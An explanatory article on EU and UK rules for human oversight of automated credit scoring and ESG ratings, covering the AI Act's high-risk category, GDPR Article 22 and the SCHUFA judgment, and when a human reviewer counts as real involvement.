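# Human oversight of automated credit scoring and ESG ratings under EU and UK rules

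## Automated scores and the people meant to check them

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person or firm is to repay a debt. An ESG rating is an opinion or score on environmental, social and governance matters. A rating firm produces it using an established methodology and expresses it in ranked categories, such as letter grades. Most credit scores come directly from a statistical model, while ESG ratings usually combine data, models and analysts' judgement. Lenders rely on credit scores to decide whom to lend to, and investors rely on ESG ratings to decide which companies to hold.

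Firms increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for credit scoring and ESG ratings, and EU and UK rules require people to supervise the systems or review their results. How much oversight the rules require depends on what the system scores and where the firm operates.

### From a loan application to a decision

Suppose a person applies online for a £5,000 loan. The lender first collects data. *Credit reference agencies*, a guide from the UK charity Child Poverty Action Group, lists the usual sources as the application form, the lender's own records if it has any, and the files of credit reference agencies. The three main UK agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, do not decide who gets a loan. They hold information on most adults, according to *Credit*, a guidance page from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator. Most of it concerns how people have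 kept up their credit and utility accounts. The rest includes past addresses, the electoral roll, court judgments and insolvencies.

A model, traditionally a points-based scorecard, then turns the data into a score. In a simplified example with invented figures, every applicant starts at 480 points. Four years at the same address adds 25 points, and using half of a card limit adds another 25. One missed payment in the past year adds 20, compared with 60 for no missed payments. An applicant with all three of these characteristics scores 550.

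The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the odds of repayment from the records of past borrowers by adding up one term for each characteristic. The lender rescales the result so that staff can read it. In the example the scale is

score = 480 + 20 × log₂(odds),

where the odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Every 20 points doubles the odds. A score of 550 means odds of about 11 to 1, or roughly an 8% chance of default.

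In the last step, the system compares the score with the lender's cut-off of 560, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, and declines the application. With a clean payment record, the same person would have scored 590 and got the loan. Unlike the score, which is an estimate, the cut-off is a business choice made by somebody at the lender. Lenders often add fixed rules and an affordability check, and some send applications with scores near the cut-off to an underwriter, an employee who decides individual cases.

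A machine-learned model can replace the scorecard at the middle step. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks, described in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025). For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests. A common design adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

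In the scorecard, a missed payment takes 40 points off every applicant's score. In the tree model, it may lower one applicant's score a great deal and another's hardly at all, depending on the combination of income, account age and many other inputs. This flexibility can make the predictions more accurate, but it also means the model can't be written as a one-page table of points. The model at least doesn't keep changing while in use, because none of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment.

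### From a company report to an ESG grade

An ESG rating starts with what a company discloses in its annual and sustainability reports and elsewhere. The rater extracts data points such as tonnes of carbon emitted, injuries per million hours worked, and the share of independent directors. It converts them to a common scale, fills gaps with estimates, and combines the results using weights.

In another invented example, a company scores 40 out of 100 on emissions, 70 on worker safety and 80 on governance. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the total is 57. If the rater publishes a B for totals from 50 to 64 and an A from 65 to 79, the company gets a B. If the weights change to 30%, 30% and 40%, the same scores total 65 and the company gets an A.

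A lender can test its credit scores against later defaults. ESG ratings usually can't be tested this way, although later losses can partly test those that aim to measure financial risk. Reviewers therefore have to check an ESG rating's data, the reasons for its weights, and whether the rater followed its own methodology.

### Four points at which a person can act

In both credit scoring and ESG rating, a person can step in before the model goes live, while it runs, during a single decision, or after that decision.

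| Point of action | Loan application | ESG rating |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the model | Validators and senior managers accept the model, its data and the cut-off | A committee or board accepts the methodology and weights |
| Watching it in use | Analysts compare predicted with actual defaults and can restrict or stop the model | Analysts look for implausible grades and for changes in the source data |
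| Deciding a single case | An underwriter confirms the model's output or overrides it | An analyst confirms or changes one company's grade before publication |
| Reviewing a decision afterwards | An employee reconsiders a refusal after the applicant objects | The rater considers a correction or complaint from the company or a user |

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the model's output. Approval and monitoring affect every case the model scores, so one good intervention at either stage can correct thousands of scores. The underwriter and the later reviewer see one file at a time. They can notice facts the model never received, but they may also accept its output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

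### Two sources of opacity

A model is opaque when a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to a score. One cause is complexity. Someone with full access to a model made of several hundred decision trees can recompute any score exactly and still be unable to give a useful explanation for it.

In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), an annex with the banks' own answers, six banks called their credit-scoring AI fully explainable, three called it partly explainable, and none chose "not explainable". But the banks had no common idea of what explainability means. Some could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not set out the detailed decision process. Many relied on feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the inputs that produced it.

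Secrecy is the other cause of opacity. In *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, Bednarz and Przhedetsky call credit scoring notoriously opaque and blame an entrenched culture of secrecy that lets financial firms avoid scrutiny. Firms have commercial reasons for secrecy, since rivals could copy a published model and applicants could game it. Even when a scorecard is simple and the lender's staff can read all of it, secrecy can leave a rejected applicant knowing only the decision.

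Complexity can prevent even the lender's own reviewer from understanding a score. Secrecy mostly affects applicants, rated companies and customers, but it can also affect the reviewer if the lender bought the score from a bureau or software vendor that will not disclose how it works.

In *Understanding the UK ESG Ratings Market*, Botsis, Ennis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 111 users and 26 providers of ESG ratings for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. Among users, 38% had difficulty accessing the methodology or data sources because the provider gave too little information, and 19% because the information was too complex. Providers that gave too little information were not necessarily being secretive, but only 58% of the providers surveyed said they offered a detailed methodology document.

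### How far lenders automate

The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI, but this figure covers any use, including preparing the minutes of meetings.

AI credit scoring looks much rarer. Ten of the banks in the ECB workshops used it, and the ECB said these were about 67% of the large banks that reported having such systems in production. That implies about 15 of the 110 banks that supplied data for 2024. But the EBA's *Special topic* lists credit scoring among several areas in which most EU banks use AI, which is hard to reconcile with the ECB's figures.

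Definitions probably explain part of the gap. Singh and colleagues noted in November 2025 that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. Arnal (2025), in *Unfit for purpose?*, raised the same doubt about well-established statistical models. A bank that decides every application with a logistic scorecard and a cut-off might report that it uses no AI in lending, even if no employee ever looks at an application.

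The human role alongside these models also varies. The ECB reports that decisions on small retail loans are "sometimes" or "often" automatic (its annex uses both words), while for other loans the model supports a human decision. Of nine banks that described the human role in their credit scoring, four said the AI supports the decision without making it, one said staff manually review the AI's decisions, one said there was no human in the loop, and three chose "other". At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked, and so had no part in making them. The sample is small and the banks were describing themselves.

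The latest UK figures cover the whole financial sector. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report, summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI. A smaller group of 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents, software that can carry out tasks with some independence. Only 2% of this group had agents with broad autonomy, and at most 9% used agents for sensitive tasks, such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year.

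A conventional scoring model with a cut-off can approve or refuse an applicant without being an agent, so those low numbers do not show that people decide most loans. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 55% of AI uses in the 2024 edition of the survey involved some automated decision-making. In the 2026 results, about 94% of the firms in the smaller group had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

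### The market for ESG ratings

Botsis and colleagues scaled up their sample to estimate that 5,400 UK financial firms use ESG ratings from outside providers, and that these firms spent about £622 million in the year to November 2024 on data products that include ratings. The spending estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from £274 million to £1,074 million, and it includes any other data in the same subscriptions. Three companies hold around 60% of the world market for ESG ratings and data. About 80 providers, possibly as many as 150, are active in the UK, and around half of users there buy from the four largest.

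Of the 26 providers in the survey, about 92% reported having quality controls, which covered both whether staff followed the methodology and whether the result was plausible. Fewer had arrangements for review or sign-off by the board or senior executives (54%), and only 27% regularly evaluated their methodologies against the resulting ratings. Larger providers were much more likely to be in the sample, so these figures are weak evidence about the many small ones.

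### Who relies on a score, and what a wrong one costs

A wrong credit score can lead a lender to refuse an applicant a loan, or to grant one the applicant cannot repay, in which case the lender loses money too. Novuna Personal Finance's *Credit Reference Agency Information Notice (CRAIN)*, a lender's copy of the bureaus' standard notice, says that organisations also search the credit files behind these scores to set insurance premiums and to assess people for jobs and tenancies.

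Many errors begin in the credit file. The ICO explains that courts often send judgments to the credit bureaus without a date of birth, so one person's judgment can be recorded against someone with the same name at the same address. The bureau generally cannot amend an entry without the permission of the company that supplied it. The three bureaus may also hold different data, because data protection law does not require lenders to report to all of them. For its *Credit Information Market Study Interim Report* (2022), the FCA obtained credit histories from each bureau for a representative sample of people, partly to see how such differences affect lending decisions.

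In the invented scorecard above, a single missed payment lowered the score from 590 to 550. If that entry were false, an employee who reviewed the refusal by rerunning the model would still get 550. Only someone who checked the file or asked the applicant would find the mistake.

Faults in the model itself need a different check. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, warned that historical data in retail credit may embed structural biases, and that bias can lead a bank to misprice risk systematically. A reviewer with one file is unlikely to notice this, because the pattern appears only across many applicants. The people who approve and monitor the model are better placed to see it.

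The costs of a wrong ESG rating fall on investors and the rated company. Some index providers weight companies by their ratings, so a wrong rating can move money towards or away from a company. Users also spend money on checking ratings. In the survey by Botsis and colleagues, 63% of those who bought ratings assigned staff to assess them, with an average of nearly three full-time employees per firm, though that average is very uncertain. One firm said it corrected wrong ratings by hand because its providers had no procedure for reissuing them.

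### A person's score and a company's grade

The biggest legal difference between credit scores and ESG ratings is whom they are about. An individual's credit score is personal data, so in defined circumstances the applicant has a right to human intervention, meaning that a person looks at an automated decision or assessment about them. A company's ESG rating normally carries no such right, because data protection law protects living people. ESG rules mainly impose duties on the rating firm, covering its methodology, disclosure and internal controls. A limited company's credit score also falls outside these personal rights, while a sole trader's generally falls within them.

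In practice the two kinds of score seldom meet. Only about 1% of the firms that use ESG ratings use them in lending decisions.

A rule can require a person at any of the four points without establishing what that person is able to do there. Machado said that a bank that cannot explain a model's behaviour in terms that are meaningful for decision-making "cannot truly control that model". It is similarly unclear whether an underwriter reviewing a single file, or an analyst reviewing a single company's grade, can really check the score.

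## Working out which oversight rules apply to a scoring system

A firm has to know which rules require a reviewer before it can judge whether its reviewers do enough. It can work out most of this by answering five questions in order, because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant.

1. Does the system score people or companies? Data protection rights and the AI Act's credit-scoring category both concern natural persons, the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies and other legal entities.
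2. Is the system AI? This matters only for the AI Act. Data protection and consumer credit law cover automated processing of any kind, including a formula in a spreadsheet.
3. Who built it, and who uses it? The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it.
4. Is its output used in the EU, the UK or both?
5. Does the firm sell the score, publish it or keep it in-house? The answer matters most for ESG ratings.

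A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer. One that buys a model is normally only a deployer, but it can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or giving a high-risk purpose to an AI system that was not previously high-risk. A bank could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system if its underwriters start using a general-purpose chatbot to assess applicants.

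The AI Act covers providers that sell into the EU and deployers based there. It also covers firms elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU, so a UK bureau that sells scores to a French bank has to comply. The UK has no equivalent of the Act's list of high-risk AI systems. A lender that operates only in the UK is subject to UK data protection law and the FCA's general rules on lending.

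### Credit scoring in the AI Act

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk. Point 5(b) covers systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest official reading of this point. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and opened a five-week consultation, but no final version had appeared by early December. Even a final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A firm that relies on one of the draft's more lenient passages risks the Commission or a court later disagreeing.

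Under the Commission's draft, creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A system is high-risk if its purpose is either to assess creditworthiness or to produce a credit score. A model that only sets interest rates is not covered, even if it uses a credit score as an input, but a model that assesses applicants and prices their loans in one process is covered. The draft also excludes systems that only value collateral, monitor existing loans for internal prudential purposes or handle complaints about decisions.

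Banks use similar models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A model used only for that purpose falls outside point 5(b), but a model that also scores applicants is covered, even if scoring is not its main purpose. If a separate scoring system uses the capital model's output as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk. Deciding whether the two are separate systems requires examining the software and its interfaces case by case.

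The draft has less support for limiting point 5(b) to "essential" services, because point 5(b) itself contains no such limit. The Commission takes it from a recital, an introductory passage that explains why the category exists. The Commission counts ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits as essential, but not premium credit cards or loans for leisure and travel. Even if the limit is valid, the provider has to show that its system is meant solely for non-essential services, so a lender that scores holiday loans and mortgages with the same model cannot rely on it.

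Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission classifies a system by its purpose, which is the same whether an underwriter makes the final decision or the decision follows automatically from a cut-off score. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a lender cannot cite it as a reason to avoid that status.

### Fraud tools, minor tasks and profiling

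The fraud exception applies when detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. A tool that spots forged payslips qualifies, even if the lender later uses its result in a credit assessment. A model that mainly estimates repayment and occasionally flags a suspicious application does not qualify. The exception does not cover systems for detecting money laundering, but they fall outside point 5(b) anyway unless they are linked to a credit assessment and meant for that use.

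Article 6(3) of the Act contains a more general exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that its system does at least one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
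- prepares material for a later assessment.

The provider assesses this itself, documents its reasoning before the system goes into use and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

However, credit scores almost never qualify for the exemption, because it is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone. The European Commission gives a person's economic situation and reliability as examples of what might be evaluated. A consumer credit score meets this definition by design, so a lender can't claim the exemption by arguing that its score is merely preparatory because an underwriter makes the final decision.

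Some supporting tools around the model can still be exempt because they do not evaluate anyone, such as software that turns scanned bank statements into text or finds duplicate applications. Marking some of an applicant's documents as more useful than others involves a judgement, so the Commission does not accept it as a narrow procedural task. A lender also cannot split a scoring system into small exempt parts. If the parts' combined output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system.

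### Whether a plain scorecard counts as AI

These rules apply only to an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A scorecard whose points staff chose by hand from experience does not meet this definition, because people wrote all of its rules. Logistic regression is harder to classify because the finished scorecard only adds up points, but a statistical procedure derived those points from data, much as a more complex procedure derives a tree model.

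The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system leave it unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI. One passage mentions it among established methods that fall outside the definition because they do not go beyond basic data processing. But that passage is about mathematical optimisation, and elsewhere the guidelines treat models that learn from labelled examples as AI. The Commission's 2026 draft does not settle the question and refers readers back to the 2025 guidelines.

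Arnal wants supervisors to give early guidance so that the Act does not overregulate well-established statistical models. The case for leaving these models out is sensible, because staff can read a scorecard line by line. But a scorecard that automatically refuses thousands of people on bad data does as much harm as a tree model that does the same. Until a court or supervisor decides, a lender with a logistic scorecard can either treat it as high-risk or record why it does not. Applicants have the same rights under data protection and consumer credit law either way.

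### Why companies and ESG ratings fall outside Annex III

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and point 5(b) covers systems that assess individuals. Under the draft guidelines, a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets and financial statements is not high-risk unless someone intends it to evaluate individuals' finances. If the provider markets one system for both companies and individuals, the whole system is in scope.

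An ESG rating normally describes a company, a fund or a security. It does not assess whether a person will repay a debt, so the creditworthiness point in Annex III does not cover it, and no other point does. The AI Act's human oversight duty therefore does not apply, however automated the rating is. A rater that uses AI does have one small duty under the Act, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026 the Act has stated that firms need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

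The rules on ESG ratings apply whether software or analysts produce the ratings, but whether they cover a particular rating depends on how it reaches its users. The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation covers firms based in the EU that publish ratings or distribute them in the EU. It also covers firms based elsewhere that distribute ratings to EU clients by subscription or other contract. It doesn't cover private ratings that a single client orders for its own use, or ratings that regulated financial firms use only internally.

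In the UK, the Treasury first had to bring the provision of ESG ratings within financial regulation, which it did through an Order that became law on 15 December 2025, as Global Relay reports. Under the final rules in the FCA's *PS26/22* (2026), firms that provide ESG ratings in the UK will need FCA authorisation from 29 June 2028, unless an exclusion applies. Applications open on 24 June 2027, with staggered windows for different firms.

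### Six examples

Suppose a bureau scores consumers with a machine-learned model and sells the scores to lenders. In the EU, the model is high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission describes a nearly identical case, with the bureau as deployer and the lender as a third party that receives the score. On that description, a lender that only buys the score may have no AI Act duties for the bureau's model, but it would have duties for its own AI model if that model combined the score with other data. The GDPR applies to both firms, and since the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment the bureau's score can itself count as an automated decision. If the bureau and its lenders deal only with UK consumers, the AI Act does not apply, but UK data protection law does.

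A bank's affordability model estimates whether an applicant's income could cover the repayments. The Commission's definition of creditworthiness includes ability to pay, so a machine-learned version is high-risk under the AI Act, and a bank that built its own has the duties of both provider and deployer. If the model only subtracts spending from income using a formula that staff wrote, it isn't AI. Under the new consumer credit rules, an applicant for an EU consumer loan can ask for human intervention whether or not the model is AI. Those rules don't cover mortgages, but the GDPR and the AI Act do.

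The credit score of a limited company falls outside point 5(b), the consumer credit rules and the rights of individuals under data protection law. The Commission considers that point 5(b) still does not apply when the lender also assesses an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. Data protection law does apply to the owner's credit file, which is personal data, so a lender that searches it has to respect the owner's rights.

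It is less clear whether a system that scores sole traders is high-risk. The Commission's draft states that sole traders count as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But an example directly below concludes that a system scoring the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. The two passages are difficult to reconcile, because a sole trader and the business are legally the same person. It is safer to treat the system as high-risk, particularly if it uses the trader's personal accounts or credit file. EU and UK data protection law protects sole traders either way, but the EU's consumer credit rules do not cover loans for business purposes.

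Which rules apply to an ESG rating sold to investors depends mostly on where it is sold. A rater that sells subscriptions to EU asset managers has been subject to the EU regime since July 2026, even if it is based in London. If it also sells to UK clients, it will need FCA authorisation from June 2028, unless an exclusion covers it.

An asset manager's in-house ESG score might use the same data and weights as the commercial rating but fall outside both regimes. In the EU, the exemption applies only while a regulated manager uses the score internally or in its own group's products and services. A manager that shows the score to outsiders in its marketing may have to publish information about its method. In the UK, a manager that does not share its scores is not providing a rating to anyone. Before sharing them with clients, it should check the exclusions in the FCA's guidance on which activities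 need authorisation.

### Start dates and the Digital Omnibus

As of December 2026 several of these regimes apply in full and others are still to come.

| Regime | What it covers in scoring | Where | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions about individuals | EU | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant, solely automated decisions about individuals | UK | 5 February 2026 |
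| ESG Ratings Regulation | ESG ratings published or distributed to others | EU | 2 July 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, through national law | Creditworthiness assessments for consumer loans, excluding mortgages | EU | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, duties for Annex III systems | AI credit scoring of natural persons | EU | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| FCA regime for ESG ratings | ESG ratings provided in the UK | UK | 29 June 2028 |

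The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the AI Act date. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Lawmakers made the change mainly because the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

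Some deployers of Annex III systems, including banks that score individuals, must also assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. This duty also starts on 2 December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

A second provision could delay the duties for much longer. If a credit-scoring system is already in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. (The European Commission's draft guidelines predate the Omnibus, and one passage still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.) A bank that launches a tree model in October 2027 could use it for years without being subject to the Act's oversight duties. The Commission refers banks to the existing definition of a material change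 to a capital model to determine whether a change is significant. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch new models before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards.

The Omnibus does not postpone the applicant's own rights. It left the GDPR's rules on automated decisions unchanged, and the consumer credit rules still apply from November 2026.

### The criticism that the credit rules overlap

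From December 2027, one online loan to an EU consumer can fall under three sets of rules about human involvement. The GDPR applies if the decision is solely automated. The consumer credit rules apply if the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even when an employee makes the decision. The AI Act applies if the model is a high-risk system, whether or not a person makes the decision. A different authority may supervise each set of rules.

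Arnal argues that the GDPR and the AI Act place overlapping and sometimes conflicting requirements on lenders, which makes it harder to know what the law requires and could hold back new scoring methods. She also doubts that lenders can comfortably rely on consent or contractual necessity as their legal ground for automated scoring under the GDPR. She proposes a legal basis written specifically for credit scoring and closer coordination between data protection and AI authorities.

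The usual reply is that the AI Act regulates how a firm builds and runs a system, while the GDPR protects the person whose data goes into it. The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions, but it did not compare the Act with the GDPR in that exercise. The EU has also eased one possible conflict. Testing a model for ethnic bias may require sensitive data that the GDPR generally forbids firms to process. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose under strict conditions, and the Omnibus extended the permission to deployers.

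Overlap is the stronger part of the criticism. A lender could train one team to meet all three sets of rules, but it would still have to record three different triggers and might have to answer to several supervisors. In a recital to the Omnibus, lawmakers urged authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations, but a recital creates no duty of its own. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate other EU law, but only for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, not for credit scoring.

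## When a credit score counts as an automated decision under EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. In consumer lending it can be hard to say who makes the decision, because a bureau calculates the score and a lender acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that only the lender decides. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, so a bureau and a lender may now each be making an automated decision about the same applicant.

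### Three conditions and three exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) divided the provision into three conditions. All of them must hold:

- there is a decision about the person, a term that the GDPR leaves undefined and the Court reads broadly;
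- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling;
- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically refuses a loan application.

The Court treats the provision as a prohibition, so a lender can break it even if no applicant objects, although the wording suggests a right that applicants have to claim.

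Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A lender that relies on contract or consent must still offer human intervention to anyone who asks for it. The decision still counts as automated, so the lender must also tell applicants about the automation and give them meaningful information about the logic behind it.

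A lender can stay outside Article 22 by giving an employee a real part in each decision. A bureau cannot do this in practice, because it produces scores in bulk and nobody there looks at individual applications. It therefore matters a great deal to bureaus whether a score counts as a decision.

### The refused loan behind the SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

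OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU found that all three conditions held. The concept of a decision was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. In assessing the score's effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

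The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If a score were only a preparatory step, the bureau would escape Article 22 even when its score determined the outcome. The applicant could not demand an explanation from the bureau, because the bureau would not have made a decision. The lender would have, but it generally could not explain a score that another firm had calculated. OQ was in much the same position, because the bureau was the only firm that knew the weights and it said it had not made a decision.

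The Court therefore ruled that a bureau's automated scoring is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The prohibition then applies to the bureau, so the bureau needs its own exception.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, said it was less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description to reach that result. The criticism is fair as a reading of the text. Whether the same number from the same software counts as a decision or only as information depends on which customer buys it. But under SCHUFA's reading, nobody would have had to explain many applicants' scores to them, and the Court had good reason to avoid that.

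### Evidence that a lender draws strongly on a score

The CJEU did not set a percentage. Its phrase "almost all cases" came from the national court's findings about how banks behave, so the outcome of another case could depend on different facts.

Suppose two lenders each receive 10,000 applications a year. They buy the same bureau score and use the same cut-off, and 2,000 applicants at each lender score below it.

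| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the 2,000 below the cut-off | 1,960 (98%) | 1,160 (58%) |
| Approved, among applicants just above the cut-off | 84% | 66% |
| Approved, among applicants just below the cut-off | 3% | 61% |

Lender A's refusal rate closely resembles the facts in SCHUFA, but it is not conclusive by itself. People with low scores often have low incomes or heavy debts, and a lender might refuse most of them for those reasons without looking at the score.

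The other two rows help distinguish between these explanations. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off carry almost the same risk, so a lender that weighs everything should approve them at similar rates. Lender A's approval rate falls by 81 percentage points at the cut-off, which is hard to explain unless the score determines the outcome. Lender B's rate falls by only 5 points.

Documents can support the figures. Software that blocks any approval below the cut-off would be strong evidence against Lender A. Lender B could produce a policy that lets underwriters approve low-scoring applicants, and files in which they recorded their reasons.

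Lender A would have a weak defence if it argued that the score is not the only factor because it also refuses 1,500 people with good scores who cannot afford the loan. The finding in SCHUFA concerned only low scores, and those refusals do not change how the lender treated the 1,960 people without good scores.

A lender may instead feed the bureau score into its own model alongside income and account history. It could rerun last year's applications with every bureau score set to the average. If the outcome changes for 2% of applicants, the lender can hardly be said to draw strongly on the bureau score, whereas a change for 50% would suggest that it does. The Court prescribed neither this test nor the comparison at the cut-off, so their results are evidence but don't set a legal threshold.

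Credit bureaus have a practical problem because lenders hold the evidence of how they use scores. The GDPR requires a bureau to be able to demonstrate its compliance, yet the bureau may never learn which applicants a lender refused. Its contracts could forbid lenders to rely mainly on the score, but that clause would achieve little if lenders behaved like Lender A. A bureau that cannot find out how its customers use the score would do better to assume that Article 22 applies.

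### When the lender's own reviewer is only a rubber stamp

The Law360 article *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as meaning that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because the banks followed the score in almost all cases. This goes a little further than the judgment, because the Court made no finding about what the banks' employees did. But it fits the Court's reasoning, since the Court looked for automation in the bureau's calculation and considered the bank's conduct only to establish how much the score affected the applicant.

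Whether the bureau's score counts as an automated decision therefore depends on how heavily the lender relies on it, whereas for the lender's own decision to refuse or approve, it depends on whether a person really took part.

A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, according to joint guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which now brings those authorities together, endorsed the guidelines later that year. Under them, an employee who routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

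The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave more practical detail in draft guidance it opened for consultation in March 2025. It noted that working conditions such as time pressure can make a reviewer's role a formality. Supervisors can check for such conditions, although the draft did not bind lenders outside the Netherlands.

Suppose an underwriter at Lender A confirms 300 refusals a day, at about a minute and a half each. Her screen shows the score and a recommendation, and only a manager can approve anyone below the cut-off. She lacks the authority, the time and most of the data she would need to change the outcome, so the refusals are very probably solely automated. At Lender B, an underwriter reads the applicant's bank statements, can phone the applicant about a missed payment, and may approve loans of up to €10,000 himself. His decisions are much more likely to fall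 outside Article 22.

The guidelines rightly set no minimum rate of overrides. Careful reviewers will usually agree with a good model's decisions, and even a careless reviewer could meet a quota by changing decisions at random.

Hiring underwriters can solve the lender's problem under Article 22 without solving the bureau's. Lender A might give its underwriters full authority and half an hour per file, but they might regard a low score as close to conclusive and still refuse 98% of the people below the cut-off. The lender could then plausibly say that its own decisions involve a person, but the bureau would have difficulty denying that the lender draws strongly on the score.

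### What German law permits

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. If it does, the scoring would fall within the exception for decisions that national law allows. The only provision that might do so was paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for using scores. For example, it restricts the use of address data and limits which unpaid debts may count.

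The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that paragraph 31 was enough, because it regulates the use of a score but not its calculation. The CJEU said that if the provision was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be operating without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition. It added that any national law replacing the provision must include safeguards for the applicant and cannot excuse scoring that breaks the GDPR's general rules, such as those on accuracy and lawfulness.

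In February 2024 the German government proposed paragraph 37a to give scoring a firmer legal basis. It would have banned certain inputs, including home addresses, social network data and payments in and out of bank accounts. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early in 2025. A bureau or lender that relies on German law as its exception should check the Act as it stood on the date of each score.

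### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA introduced a much simpler score on 17 March 2026. Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the new model uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and scores each person from 0 to 999. It replaces six scores for different industries, so consumers and firms now see the same number. Consumers can look up their data and score free of charge and, in principle, recalculate the score themselves.

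SCHUFA gives someone with no record of payment problems 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a problem debt receives 100 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. A settled debt therefore lowers the score by 164 points at first and by 112 after two years. If the debt is unresolved, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

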